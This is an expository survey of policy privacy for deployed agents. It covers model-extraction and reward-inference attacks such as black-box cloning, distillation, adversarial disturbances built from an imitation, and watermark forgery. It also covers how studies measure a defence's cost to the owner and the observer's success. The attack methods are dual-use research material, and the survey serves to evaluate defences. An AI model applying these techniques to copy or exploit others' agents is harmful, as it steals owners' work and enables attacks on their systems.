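# Policy privacy and task performance: how defences for deployed agents are measured

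## What a private policy is and how a defence is tested

Policy privacy is the protection of information that an artificial agent's behaviour could reveal to observers. An agent is a program that takes a series of actions, such as a controller that keeps a walking robot upright or a language model that searches an online shop and places an order. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose an action in each situation. Someone who watches the agent for long enough, or who can send it situations and read its responses, collects examples of these choices. They may be able to use the examples to copy the policy or to infer something that the agent's owner would rather keep private.

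An owner can defend a private policy at deployment by changing what the agent does or shows. A deployment-time defence might add randomness to the agent's choices, switch among several policies, or send a robot to its destination by a roundabout route. These changes usually make the agent somewhat worse at its own job, so studies report both the owner's loss and the observer's success. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they measure each.

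### Policies, returns and Q-values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023), in a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, give the example of a robot that looks for an object on a grid. It can step up, down, left or right, and it receives a higher reward for a step towards the object than for a step into an obstacle.

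A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent will take action a in state s. The return is the total reward of an episode. Later rewards are usually discounted, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of r₂ = 10 adds 8.1 to the return.

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Q-values matter for privacy because they show how much expected return the agent loses by deviating from its policy. If the agent's usual action has a Q-value of 10 and another action has 9.5, taking the other action once lowers the expected return by 0.5, which an owner may accept in order to confuse an observer.

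The same terms also apply to language-model agents. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026), a study of agents that handle private facts about a user, takes the agent's situation to be the history so far, which consists of the user's message, the agent's earlier actions and the response to each. The complete record of a run is a trajectory, like the record of a robot's states and actions.

### Three kinds of secret

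Papers use "policy privacy" to mean protecting a skill, a purpose, or private facts. A defence that protects one can leave the others exposed.

The skill is the policy itself, which took money and expertise to produce. An observer steals it by training a copy that performs the task about as well. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes accuracy extraction, where the aim is a copy that earns a similar return by any actions, from fidelity extraction, where the aim is a copy that acts as the original does, including its mistakes. A rival who wants a free product needs only accuracy, while someone who plans to exploit the original's weaknesses needs fidelity.

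The purpose is the reward or goal behind the behaviour. A vehicle's route may show where it is heading before it arrives, and a patrol's timetable may show which site its owner values most. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "privacy" to mean keeping an observer uncertain about the purpose and "deception" to mean leading the observer to a false belief about it.

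Private facts are facts about the world or a user that an agent's actions reveal but that are not part of its skill or goal. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, showed this with navigation agents trained on grid maps that imitated real floor plans. The agents sensed only the distance to obstacles in eight directions. The attacker could query a trained policy and knew the reward function and some rules about the floor plans (all free space connects, and there is exactly one goal). It then searched possible floor plans for one whose best policy resembled the policy under attack. For agents trained with a policy-gradient method, the search recovered 95.83% of the plan on average. The maps were small, and Pan and colleagues gave the attacker this much knowledge to study a worst case. In one example, the agent walked the same path after they had removed every obstacle,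 so its route still revealed the old walls.

With language-model agents, the private fact usually belongs to a user, and different parties see different parts of the run. *Indistinguishable Agents* defines an observer as any party that receives part of the trajectory, and lists in a table which fields each party may learn. The observer knows the agent, the task and the candidate values of the secret, and tries to identify the true value from the part of the trajectory it receives.

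### Who watches, and with what methods

A passive observer records what the agent does during its ordinary work, so the recordings cover only the situations the agent meets, in the proportions it meets them. A querying observer submits inputs and reads the outputs but cannot see the model's internals, which is known as black-box access. Stealing a model this way is called model extraction. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) says the attack needs only a model that accepts repeated queries and gives responses specific enough to learn from. A more sophisticated attacker picks each new query where the current copy is least certain. Querying gives more control than watching, but the observer may not know which inputs are realistic.

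Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to copy a skill. The observer takes recorded pairs of situation and action and trains a model to predict the action from the situation. When the clone acts for itself, a small error takes it slightly off the recorded path, where it has fewer examples and errs more, so the errors compound. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) makes the general point for robots that a good fit to recorded data is not enough, because a policy must also perform well in the situations its own actions create. A clone can therefore predict the original's actions accurately and still have a poor clone return, which is the return it earns when it performs the task itself. A related method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains the copy against a second network that learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the original's.

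Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer an agent's purpose from its behaviour. It assumes the behaviour is good or optimal and looks for a reward function that would make it so, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that maximises it. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and many less trivial rewards fit any given behaviour equally well, so IRL methods need further assumptions to choose among them. An observer who finds the right reward gains more than a clone would give, because the reward can guide behaviour in situations the original agent never faced. Pan and colleagues compare IRL, which infers the reward when the workings of the environment are known, with their floor-plan attack, which infers the environment when the reward is known.

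Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers developed it to compress large networks into small ones, with the cooperation of the teacher's owner and often with access to the original training data. It becomes model extraction when the owner is unwilling. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attackers who have data like the teacher's from those who must synthesise queries and refine them based on the answers. When the teacher is a language-model agent, the student can learn from whole trajectories of tool use, and outsiders have begun to look for traces of this in released models. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares 18 models from eight providers on habits that the task does not require, such as redundant tool calls. Shared habits of this kind are consistent with distillation, though common training data could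 also produce them.

### Policy-copying attacks from 2019 to 2024

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) recorded between 1,000 and 5,000 steps of agents playing CartPole, a standard beginner's task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Their observer did not interfere with the recorded agent, but it saw the agent's rewards as well as its actions and had a replica of the environment. The observer trained an imitation on the recordings, then used it to train a second agent that chose when to disturb what the victim saw. With an average of six to eleven disturbances per episode, the victims fell 478 to 491 points short of the maximum return, in a task whose episodes last 500 steps. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every disturbance had its intended effect, so those figures overstate the attack's effect.

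They also tried the more usual attack, which computes small input changes on the imitation and applies them to the victim. Against one type of agent, these changed the victim's action about 175 times per episode when the imitation was trained on 5,000 observations, and about three times when it was trained on 1,000. The imitations had not yet learned to balance the pole optimally. If they had been judged only by their return, the copying might have been called a failure, even though they were good enough to do serious damage.

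Chen and colleagues gave their observer less information. It could run the victim in its normal environment and see states and chosen actions, but not the training rewards, the training algorithm, or the policy's action probabilities. The attack first classified the victim's training algorithm into one of five families, using a sequence of up to 200 actions. On Cart-Pole, its average accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 20% by chance. It then ran adversarial imitation with an algorithm from the chosen family. Copies made with an algorithm from the correct family often matched the victim's return, and for one algorithm the copy's action probabilities stayed very close to the victim's on 97% of states. Copies rarely achieved high returns when the family was wrong.

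The result has two limitations. The procedure repeats until some copy equals the victim's return, so the observer must be able to measure return after all. Chen and colleagues also estimate that the imitation stage takes about as many resources as training a new model from scratch. In a task as easy to train for as Cart-Pole, an attacker who wanted only the skill could have trained a model without copying the victim. Copying did produce a model that behaved like the victim, whereas a fresh model trained with the same algorithm behaved quite differently.

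Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024), in *Stealthy Imitation*, gave the observer no access to the environment. It can send a control policy lists of numbers and read the actions that come back, but it doesn't know what the numbers mean or what range they normally take. The attack starts by guessing that each input follows a bell curve around zero. It queries the victim policy with samples from those curves, trains a clone on the answers, and trains a network to tell the clone from the victim. It then shifts the curves toward the inputs where the two are easiest to tell apart, and repeats the cycle. The method assumes that a policy behaves simply outside the region in which it trained, so states that are hard to imitate are probably ones the victim visits. Tests on 600 trial distributions for each task supported this, with rank correlations of −0.78 to −0.84 between imitation error and distance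 from the victim's true states.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a clone made with five million queries achieved 97% of the victim's return, compared with 70% for the best rival method. After 50 million queries, clones achieved 98% on Hopper, 101% on the two-legged Walker2D and 47% on HalfCheetah. Results on a simulated robot arm ranged from about 100% for reaching to 21% for sliding an object to a target. In the sliding task, the arm acts at the start and then waits, and Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the clone mostly learned to wait.

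These experiments show that copying works in simulation, on fairly small policies, for observers with very different resources. The evidence has not grown much since. The October 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described extraction attacks on deep reinforcement learning as limited, and discussed Chen's and Zhuang's attacks among its examples.

### Neighbouring forms of protection

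Training-data privacy protects the people whose records went into a model. Its usual tool is differential privacy, a guarantee that the outcome of training would have been nearly as likely if any one person's data had been left out. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) builds this guarantee into a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The guarantee may still give a policy's owner little protection against somebody who watches the finished policy. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) points out that when a robot has been adapted to one person's tastes, anybody with access to the adapted policy can infer that person's preferences, however secure the training set is.

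A privacy definition stated in terms of behaviour can still protect the training data rather than the policy. *Rethinking Privacy in RL for Sequential Decision-making in the Age of LLMs* (2025) proposes a limit on how much the distribution of trajectories may shift between policies learned from adjacent training sets, meaning sets that differ only slightly. If training produced the same policy whatever the data, it would fully satisfy this limit, but an observer could still copy the policy.

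Watermarking lets an owner recognise a copy of an agent's behaviour, but does not prevent the copying. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) insert extra "hook" actions at decision points in recorded trajectories. A model trained on the recordings produces those actions much more often when a secret key is present. Across agents for mathematics, web search and software engineering, detection reached an average AUC of 94.3, where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

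A copied policy does not always keep the watermark. Chen and colleagues copied Cart-Pole policies that were watermarked with set responses to abnormal states, and the copies kept the full return but lost the watermark. An observer of normal operation never sees those states, whereas the hook actions of Meng and colleagues are in the data that the copier uses. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the opposite failure, forgery, in which an attacker learns an owner's secret preferences from marked logs and rewrites unmarked trajectories to match. Against several earlier schemes, more logs led to more successful forgeries.

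### The parts of an evaluation

A test of a deployment-time defence needs five parts. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a countermeasure to their own attack, and that test shows how much each part can affect the result.

1. A defence with a setting, the adjustable number that makes it stronger or weaker. Here the policy answers with a random action whenever a query falls outside the valid input range. The setting is the width of that range, which Zhuang and colleagues fixed at the extremes seen in training.
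2. A measure of utility loss, the drop in the owner's performance that the defence causes. Zhuang and colleagues argue that there is none, since valid queries still get correct answers. That holds as long as the working agent never meets a genuine state beyond its training range.
3. An observer with stated means. This one has 50 million queries and no environment. An observer who watches the agent at its normal work would see only valid states, and the defence would do nothing to stop them. The statement of means should also cover whether the observer is adaptive, which is to say knows that a defence may be in use and adjusts the attack to it.
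4. A measure of the observer's success. Zhuang and colleagues divide the clone's return by the victim's. With the defence in place this ratio was 0% on Hopper, 7% on Walker2D and 4% on HalfCheetah.
5. A rule for comparing the owner's loss with the observer's success. With a single setting and no claimed loss, a before-and-after comparison is enough. Most defences cost more as they grow stronger, and a study then has to run them at several settings and plot the owner's performance against the observer's success, which gives a trade-off curve.

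## How the owner's loss is measured

Suppose a delivery robot scores 100 points per shift with its best policy and 20 when it picks actions at random. Its owner switches on a defence, and the score falls to 90. A study could accurately report the loss as 10 points, 10 per cent of the original score, or 12.5 per cent of the range between the random and best scores.

### Points, percentages and the usable range

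The raw difference in return is the simplest measure, and it suits an owner who knows what a point is worth, but it is a poor way to compare tasks. In the table of Atari reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), a professional human player averages 12.1 points at Boxing and 42,054.7 at Seaquest. A loss of 10 points would be most of the Boxing score but a negligible part of the Seaquest score.

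A percentage removes the units but needs a meaningful zero, which most reward scales lack. If the robot's owner deducts a fixed charge of 50 points from every shift, every policy scores 50 less and the ranking of policies stays the same. The percentage loss doubles:

| | Original score | After a fixed charge of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best, defended, random | 100, 90, 20 | 50, 40, −30 |
| Raw loss | 10 points | 10 points |
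| Percentage loss | 10% | 20% |
| Share of usable range | 12.5% | 12.5% |

With a charge of 100, the best policy scores zero and the percentage has no meaning. Real tasks have this problem too. In Pong, the random player averages −20.7 and the human 14.6. A defence that lowered a player's score from 14.6 to 7.3 would halve it, but the drop would be only 21% of the range between the random and human scores.

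The last row of the table comes from normalising the score between two reference points. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) gives the usual formula for Atari games:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

A random player then scores 0 and the human 1. To measure a defence, the undefended policy takes the human's place, and the owner's loss is

(undefended − defended) / (undefended − random).

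For the robot this is (100 − 90) / (100 − 20) = 0.125. Both reference points matter. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari games as a test bed, describes a problem with dividing by the random player's score alone. In Freeway that score is close to zero, so learning agents that scored 10 to 20 points had normalised scores in the thousands.

Normalising removes the arbitrary zero, but someone still has to choose the reference points. A random policy is a generous floor, because few owners would deploy one. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a study of agents that defend computer networks, includes a random policy among its references but uses a fixed rule based on standard practice as the operational floor. If a simple fixed-route program would earn the delivery robot 60 points, the trained policy gains 40 points over it, and the defence loses 10 of those, or 25%.

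Raising the upper reference can make a defence look better in the same way. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) applies the usual human-normalised score to human world records and finds a median of about 4,400%, against 200% for Rainbow, a leading algorithm of the time. Rainbow therefore looks superhuman against the usual human reference but is far below the world records. If a better robot could score 180 and that became the upper reference, the delivery robot's loss would shrink to 10 points in 160, or 6.25%, although its owner would be no better off.

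The same loss can look large or small depending on the scale used to measure it. In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) trained a group of policies that is hard to clone. The agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid and loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. An optimal policy averages −9 and the defended group averaged −16.24, a loss of 7.24 points. That is 80% of the optimal score, 20% of the range between the optimal score and that of a barely trained policy used for comparison (−44.59), and 8% of the range between the optimal score and the worst possible score (−100). Zhan and colleagues write that the group loses little performance, a description that fits the 8% better than the 80%. In this task, however, the percentage of the optimal score is meaningful because a number of steps has a true zero, and the defended agent takes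 about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the goal as an optimal one.

### A minimum return set in advance

Some defences let the owner set a minimum acceptable return, then seek as much privacy as that minimum allows. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes two such methods. In one, the owner can set the minimum anywhere between the return of a uniformly random policy and that of the optimal policy. In the other, the lower limit is the return of a policy trained on a reward that steers it away from good behaviour, and this return may be lower than the random policy's.

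The minimum limits how much return the owner can lose, but the actual loss may be smaller. If a robot would score 100 without the defence and its minimum is 85, a score of 90 is a loss of 10 points, not 15. Some defences are written with a minimum but don't enforce it. Zhan and colleagues state their goal with a lower bound on the group's return, but their training method replaces the bound with a weight β on the clone's return. An owner who uses this method picks β and finds out afterwards what return the policies earn.

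A defence can also fix the level of privacy instead of the owner's loss. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets the amount of masking with a coefficient η between 0 and 1, then searches for behaviour that shrinks the margin by which the data fit the owner's true preferences to at most (1 − η) of its original size. An owner who needs a certain level of privacy may prefer this approach, but must then measure the resulting loss.

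In control engineering, the owner's requirement may be a tracking requirement, which limits how far the agent can stray from its intended motion, rather than a return. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) pairs such a requirement with a privacy constraint and analyses when an agent can satisfy both. The result is a yes or no for each pair of limits, which does not convert into a percentage loss.

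### Success rates and graded answers

When a task has a clear end, studies often count successes. The success rate is a special case of expected return, in which the agent gets one point for finishing and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. It has a natural zero and maximum, but it can make a loss look small. If a robot delivers 98 of 100 parcels without the defence and 96 with it, the success rate falls by only two points, but the number of failures doubles. The success rate also does not measure how late the parcels were.

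For models that answer questions, the owner's loss is measured as a drop in accuracy or in agreement with the undefended model. *MISLEADER* (2025), a defence against model extraction, defines utility as one minus the ratio of the prediction loss to its maximum possible value. This utility depends on the distribution of inputs, so the same defended model can have different utilities on ordinary users' queries and on an attacker's.

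Language-model agents often do work that has no single right answer, so someone has to judge how well they did it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect the person they act for. A judge scores the task utility of each reply as 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 and must cite evidence from the conversation. The training reward is U − λL, where U is task utility, L is the leakage of protected information and λ sets how heavily leakage is penalised. In control models trained only for capability, short evasive replies lowered both leakage and utility. Without a separate utility score, these replies would have looked like good privacy protection. The score is only as reliable as the judge, and its four levels are too coarse to show a small loss in a single reply, though averages over many replies can show one.

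### Promised loss and realised loss

An owner can promise a limit on the loss before running the defended agent, or run it and measure the actual loss. These limits are usually based on Q-values.

Let π be the undefended policy. Suppose the defended agent only ever takes actions whose Q-value under π is at most c below that of π's own choice. If it deviates on the first step and then follows π, it loses at most c, which is simply what the Q-value means. If it also deviates on the second step, it loses at most another c there, which discounting reduces to γc when counted from the start. A third deviation adds at most γ²c, and so on. The total loss is therefore at most

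c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves, gives the same bound. By the lemma, the gap in value between two policies is 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the new policy's actions. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state, both under the old policy. The average is over the states that the new policy visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily.

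Because of the factor 1/(1 − γ), small losses per step can add up to a large total loss. If the robot's score is a discounted return with γ = 0.99, the factor is 100. Giving up at most c = 0.1 per step then limits the total loss to 10 points, while c = 0.5 limits it to 50. If the robot deviates on only a fifth of its steps, it gives up at most 0.1 per step on average even with c = 0.5, and the limit is again 10.

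Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, use limits of this kind for a defence that sometimes picks a random action whose Q-value lies within ρ of the best. If the agent keeps its usual action with probability δ, they put the expected loss from any one state at no more than (1 − δ)ρ, and the undiscounted loss over N steps at no more than Nρ. The single-state limit is safe only if the agent deviates once and then returns to its original policy. If the agent keeps deviating, the limit over N steps applies, and it can be very loose. With ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps per shift, it would allow the delivery robot to lose 100 points. Piazza and Behzadan stress that their constraint concerns expected loss, which is not the true loss in performance.

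A guarantee about discounted return may also not cover the score that a study reports, which is often undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 points 500 steps ahead adds only about 0.66 to the current Q-value, so an action that forfeits it has only a slightly lower Q-value, even though it takes 100 points off the undiscounted score.

The bound also depends on the quality of the Q-values, which a trained agent only estimates. An error that raised every estimate equally would do no harm, because the differences between them would stay the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains that in practice overestimation varies between states and actions, which distorts the differences a defence relies on. If each estimate may be wrong by ε in either direction, an action that appears to lose c may actually lose c + 2ε, and the bound becomes (c + 2ε) / (1 − γ). For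 the robot with c = 0.1, errors of 0.05 double the guaranteed limit from 10 points to 20.

In *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022), a robot's network trained with γ = 0.99 predicted Q-values of 50 to 55, far from the values computed from the rewards it received in testing. Even modest errors matter at this discount factor. Under a bound by Singh and Yee, set out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an agent that acts on state values with an error of ε can fall as much as 2γε/(1 − γ) short of optimal, which is 198ε when γ = 0.99.

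Even with accurate Q-values, the bound gives only the worst-case loss. The actual loss may be much smaller, and Piazza and Behzadan note that a randomised policy can even beat the original if the original was not optimal. A bound is useful for choosing a setting, but an owner has to run the agent to measure the loss at that setting.

### What the mean return leaves out

The robot's average of 90 could come from scoring 90 every day, or from scoring 100 on nine days out of ten and 0 on the tenth, when it drives into a canal. An owner would treat these very differently. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend plotting, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceed it. Treating each of the robot's days as a run makes the failures visible. The line for the consistent robot stays at 100% up to a score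 of 90, while the line for the robot that fails one day in ten drops to 90% just above zero.

Retraining also adds variation, because random starting values and chance events during learning can make two agents trained by the same method differ. One good agent is therefore weak evidence about the method. Chirra and colleagues show a wide gap between the best and worst of five training runs for an earlier noise-based defence.

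The task score, or return, leaves out some harms. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* studies robustness rather than privacy, but its 2026 experiments show the benefit of measuring safety separately from return. One group of simulated cars drove more slowly and earned 721 to 794 points, against 853 for the standard controller. They also incurred no safety cost under attacks of moderate strength. Return alone would show only the 7% to 15% loss. A separate safety measure can also reveal harm, for example if a roundabout route takes a delivery robot through a crowd.

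Unpredictability may itself be a harm. Zhan and colleagues remark, when discussing what would make a stolen copy useless, that nobody should deploy an unpredictable robot among people. The remark also applies to the owner's robot if the defence works by making it unpredictable, and a reward for reaching the goal quickly does not measure this harm.

An agent's return reflects delay and computation only if the reward penalises them. The grid task of Zhan and colleagues penalises each step, so its return reflects a longer route but not the time a processor needs to choose the next move. A defence that runs several models before every action could leave the return unchanged and still make the agent too slow or too expensive to use.

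### What a utility figure needs

The owner's loss is the difference in performance between a defended agent and an undefended control. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) compared each privacy-preserving algorithm with its non-private version. They measured average discounted return at test time on 24 grid maps and repeated each experiment ten times. The defended agent and the control must also be scored by the same procedure. Agarwal and colleagues found that one algorithm looked worse than a rival in published figures but scored far above it under the rival's procedure, which reported maximum rather than final performance.

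The number of runs matters because the losses are often small. Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 training runs were usual in deep reinforcement learning. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times on a set of 26 Atari games. When they compared separate sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, the median scores could differ by 20%. A reported loss of 10% from a handful of runs may therefore be noise. Averages that drop the top and bottom quarters of scores varied less than the medians.

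An interval makes this visible. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses the common approximation for a 95% confidence interval,

mean ± 1.96 σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation across n independent runs. The standard deviation describes how much runs differ, while the interval describes how uncertain their mean is. Suppose the delivery robot's scores come from five training runs with the defence and five without, each set with a standard deviation of 8. The interval for the 10-point loss then stretches from about 0.1 to 19.9. Even that is optimistic, because 1.96 is too small a multiplier for so few runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes an example with ten runs in which four of the intervals it compares missed the true mean, while one that did contain it came from a method whose intervals are usually too wide to be useful.

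The claim determines what counts as a run. *Training Hybrid Quantum Policies with Classical Surrogates for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests each of its 75 trained agents on 30 episodes and treats the agents, not the episodes, as its statistical units, which is right for a claim about a method. An owner who wants to know how much a defence reduces one particular robot's performance can compare many episodes on that robot with the defence on and off, which removes the variation between training runs. This works for defences that alter a finished policy's actions, but not for those that require a new policy.

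Finally, the test tasks should occur in the same proportions as in use. A detour takes the robot almost no extra time on a street grid with many equally short routes, but it may take up half the shift in a town with one bridge.

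## How the observer's success is measured

The right measure of the observer's success depends on the kind of secret. A rival who wants the delivery robot's skill succeeds by building a robot that delivers equally well, while a thief may only need to learn which customer receives jewellery. Even for a single secret, there are several measures, and a defence can succeed by one and fail by another.

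### Copies of the policy

Clone return is the most direct measure of a stolen skill. Zhuang and colleagues divided it by the original's return, but with a defence, the original's return can be measured with the defence on or off. If a robot scores 100 points undefended and 90 defended, a clone that scores 60 has 60% of the undefended return but 67% of the defended return. If a bad defence cut the robot's score to 30 and the clone also scored 30, the clone would have 100% of the defended return, although it would be nearly useless.

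Action agreement is the share of situations in which the clone picks the same action as the original. It is easy to compute, because the tester needs only recordings that the clone did not train on, and it suits an attacker who wants to predict the original's mistakes. But it is a poor guide to the clone's skill. Suppose a robot has to take a parcel five blocks east and one block north. The original drives east first, and the clone drives north first. They agree at only the last of the six points where the original makes a decision, so agreement is 17%, yet both arrive after six moves and earn the same return. Conversely, a clone that matches the original at 499 of 500 decisions but misses the turn onto the town's only bridge has 99.8% agreement and fails every delivery to the far bank.

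Agreement is also a poor measure for random policies. If the original picks each of two actions half the time, a perfect clone that chooses independently will agree with it only half the time. A defence that adds randomness therefore lowers agreement even when the copy is exact. Comparing the action probabilities avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two action distributions and measures how far each lies from the average. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. If the original turns left with probability 0.9 and right otherwise, and the clone turns left with probability 0.6, the divergence is 0.09 bits. Comparing only their preferred actions would show full agreement, since both robots prefer left.

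The formal definition of extraction in the same work requires an attack to keep both the gap in reward and the distance between actions within set limits. However, the definition compares the original policy and the clone on the same sequence of states, so it misses the errors that compound when the clone acts on its own. Measuring how much skill was stolen therefore requires running the clone.

A clone's return also depends on how much data the observer has recorded. The rival's clone might score 60 after 50 recorded shifts and 95 after 500, because random actions average out over more recordings. The number of demonstrations a clone needs to match the original shows whether a defence prevents copying or only delays it. A delay may be enough for an owner who replaces the policy every 100 shifts.

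### What the observer could do without watching

A clone's score includes whatever the rival could have achieved without any recordings. Suppose the clone scores 98 when the defence is off and 60 when it is on. The rival also knows something about deliveries, and a robot built with the same budget and street maps but no recordings scores 55. Watching the undefended robot was worth 98 − 55 = 43 points to the rival, while watching the defended one is worth only 5. The defence has removed

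(98 − 60) / (98 − 55) = 38 / 43 ≈ 88%

of what watching was worth. The plain fall in the clone's score, from 98 to 60, is only 39%.

This no-observation baseline can also show that an attack achieved little. On Cart-Pole, for example, a newcomer with the budget of Chen's attack may reach full return without recordings. If so, a clone return of 100% is weak evidence that watching revealed the skill. The comparison is fair only if both copiers have the same resources apart from the recordings. It is also unreliable when watching helped little. If the scores were 98 with recordings and 96 without, one point of noise would change the result by half. A result above 100% would mean that the clone did worse with the recordings than without them, and a rival who could test the clone would discard them.

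The same idea applies to any kind of secret. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) describes leakage as how much the observations improve an attacker's ability to guess a secret.

### Inferred rewards

An observer who uses IRL infers a reward function, which a tester can compare with the true one. The size of the numerical difference between the two is not a good measure of the observer's success. Doubling a reward function changes its values but not the behaviour it leads to, while a tiny reward function and its negative are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. Partly for this reason, a differential-privacy budget that hides small numerical changes in a reward can fail to predict how much an observer learns.

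Pearson correlation solves the problem of units. It measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so doubling the inferred reward or adding a constant to it has no effect. But rewards can differ in other ways that do not affect behaviour. Suppose the true reward gives 10 for a delivery, and the observer infers a reward that also adds 6 when the robot drives onto the bridge and subtracts 6 when it drives off. Without discounting, every completed delivery still totals 10, so the two rewards rank all routes the same, but their correlation is below 1.

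This kind of change, called potential shaping, attaches a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run the additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, which no policy can change.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores shaping, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. It first replaces each reward R with a standard form,

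C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over random states S and S′ and a random action A. Shaping raises the reward for entering the bridge by γΦ(bridge). It also lowers the reward for every step that starts on the bridge by Φ(bridge), and the first term in the brackets adds γ times the average reward of those steps, so the two changes cancel. The second term cancels the effect of the state that the robot leaves, and the third removes constants. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of steps and converts it to a distance,

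D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 1 between exact opposites and 0 between rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still treats invariance to these three differences as crucial for comparing rewards directly.

Uncorrelated rewards have an EPIC distance of 0.71. In 2024 Chirra and colleagues reported an average distance of 0.69 for one of their deceptive defences in a four-room grid world. By this measure the observer had learned almost nothing about the reward, though 0.69 is easy to misread as meaning it had learned 31%. The average Pearson correlation in that test was 0.03, which the distance formula converts to 0.70. The two measures match almost as closely in most of Chirra and colleagues' other results, so reporting both adds little independent evidence.

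A large EPIC distance can make a defence look better than it is. The formula samples states at random, so it includes impossible steps, such as a jump from the depot to a customer across town. Gleave and colleagues chose this design so that the distance would not depend on how a particular environment works. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates a learned reward outside the situations it was learned from, where its values are inaccurate. An inferred reward may therefore have a large distance because of impossible steps and still be accurate on real streets.

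The mathematical guarantee also doesn't help an owner, who needs to know that an agent pursuing the inferred reward will lose much when the EPIC distance is large. Gleave and colleagues prove only that the agent loses little, compared with pursuing the true reward, when the distance is small. They also show that no distance can guarantee a large loss in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, so pursuing any inferred reward loses nothing.

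The STARC metrics of Skalse and colleagues use the environment's actual dynamics and give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of loss, which covers all pairs of policies and not just optimal ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that without a lower bound, two rewards can be far apart even though pursuing one leads to little loss under the other. An owner who treats a large distance as evidence of privacy is therefore relying on the lower bound.

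A tester can instead train a policy on the inferred reward and measure the true reward it earns. This shows what the observer could do with the inferred reward, in the same units as clone return. The training takes a lot of compute, and a low score may mean only that it failed. A wrong reward can also produce a high score. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. Suppose the true values are 10, 6 and 0 and the inferred values are 10, 0 and 6. An agent trained on either reward goes to A, so the one trained on the inferred reward earns the full return. Yet if the comparison gives equal weight to arriving at each place, the correlation between the two rewards is only 0.29 and the EPIC distance is 0.60. If A closes, an agent that pursues the inferred reward goes to C, the worst place.

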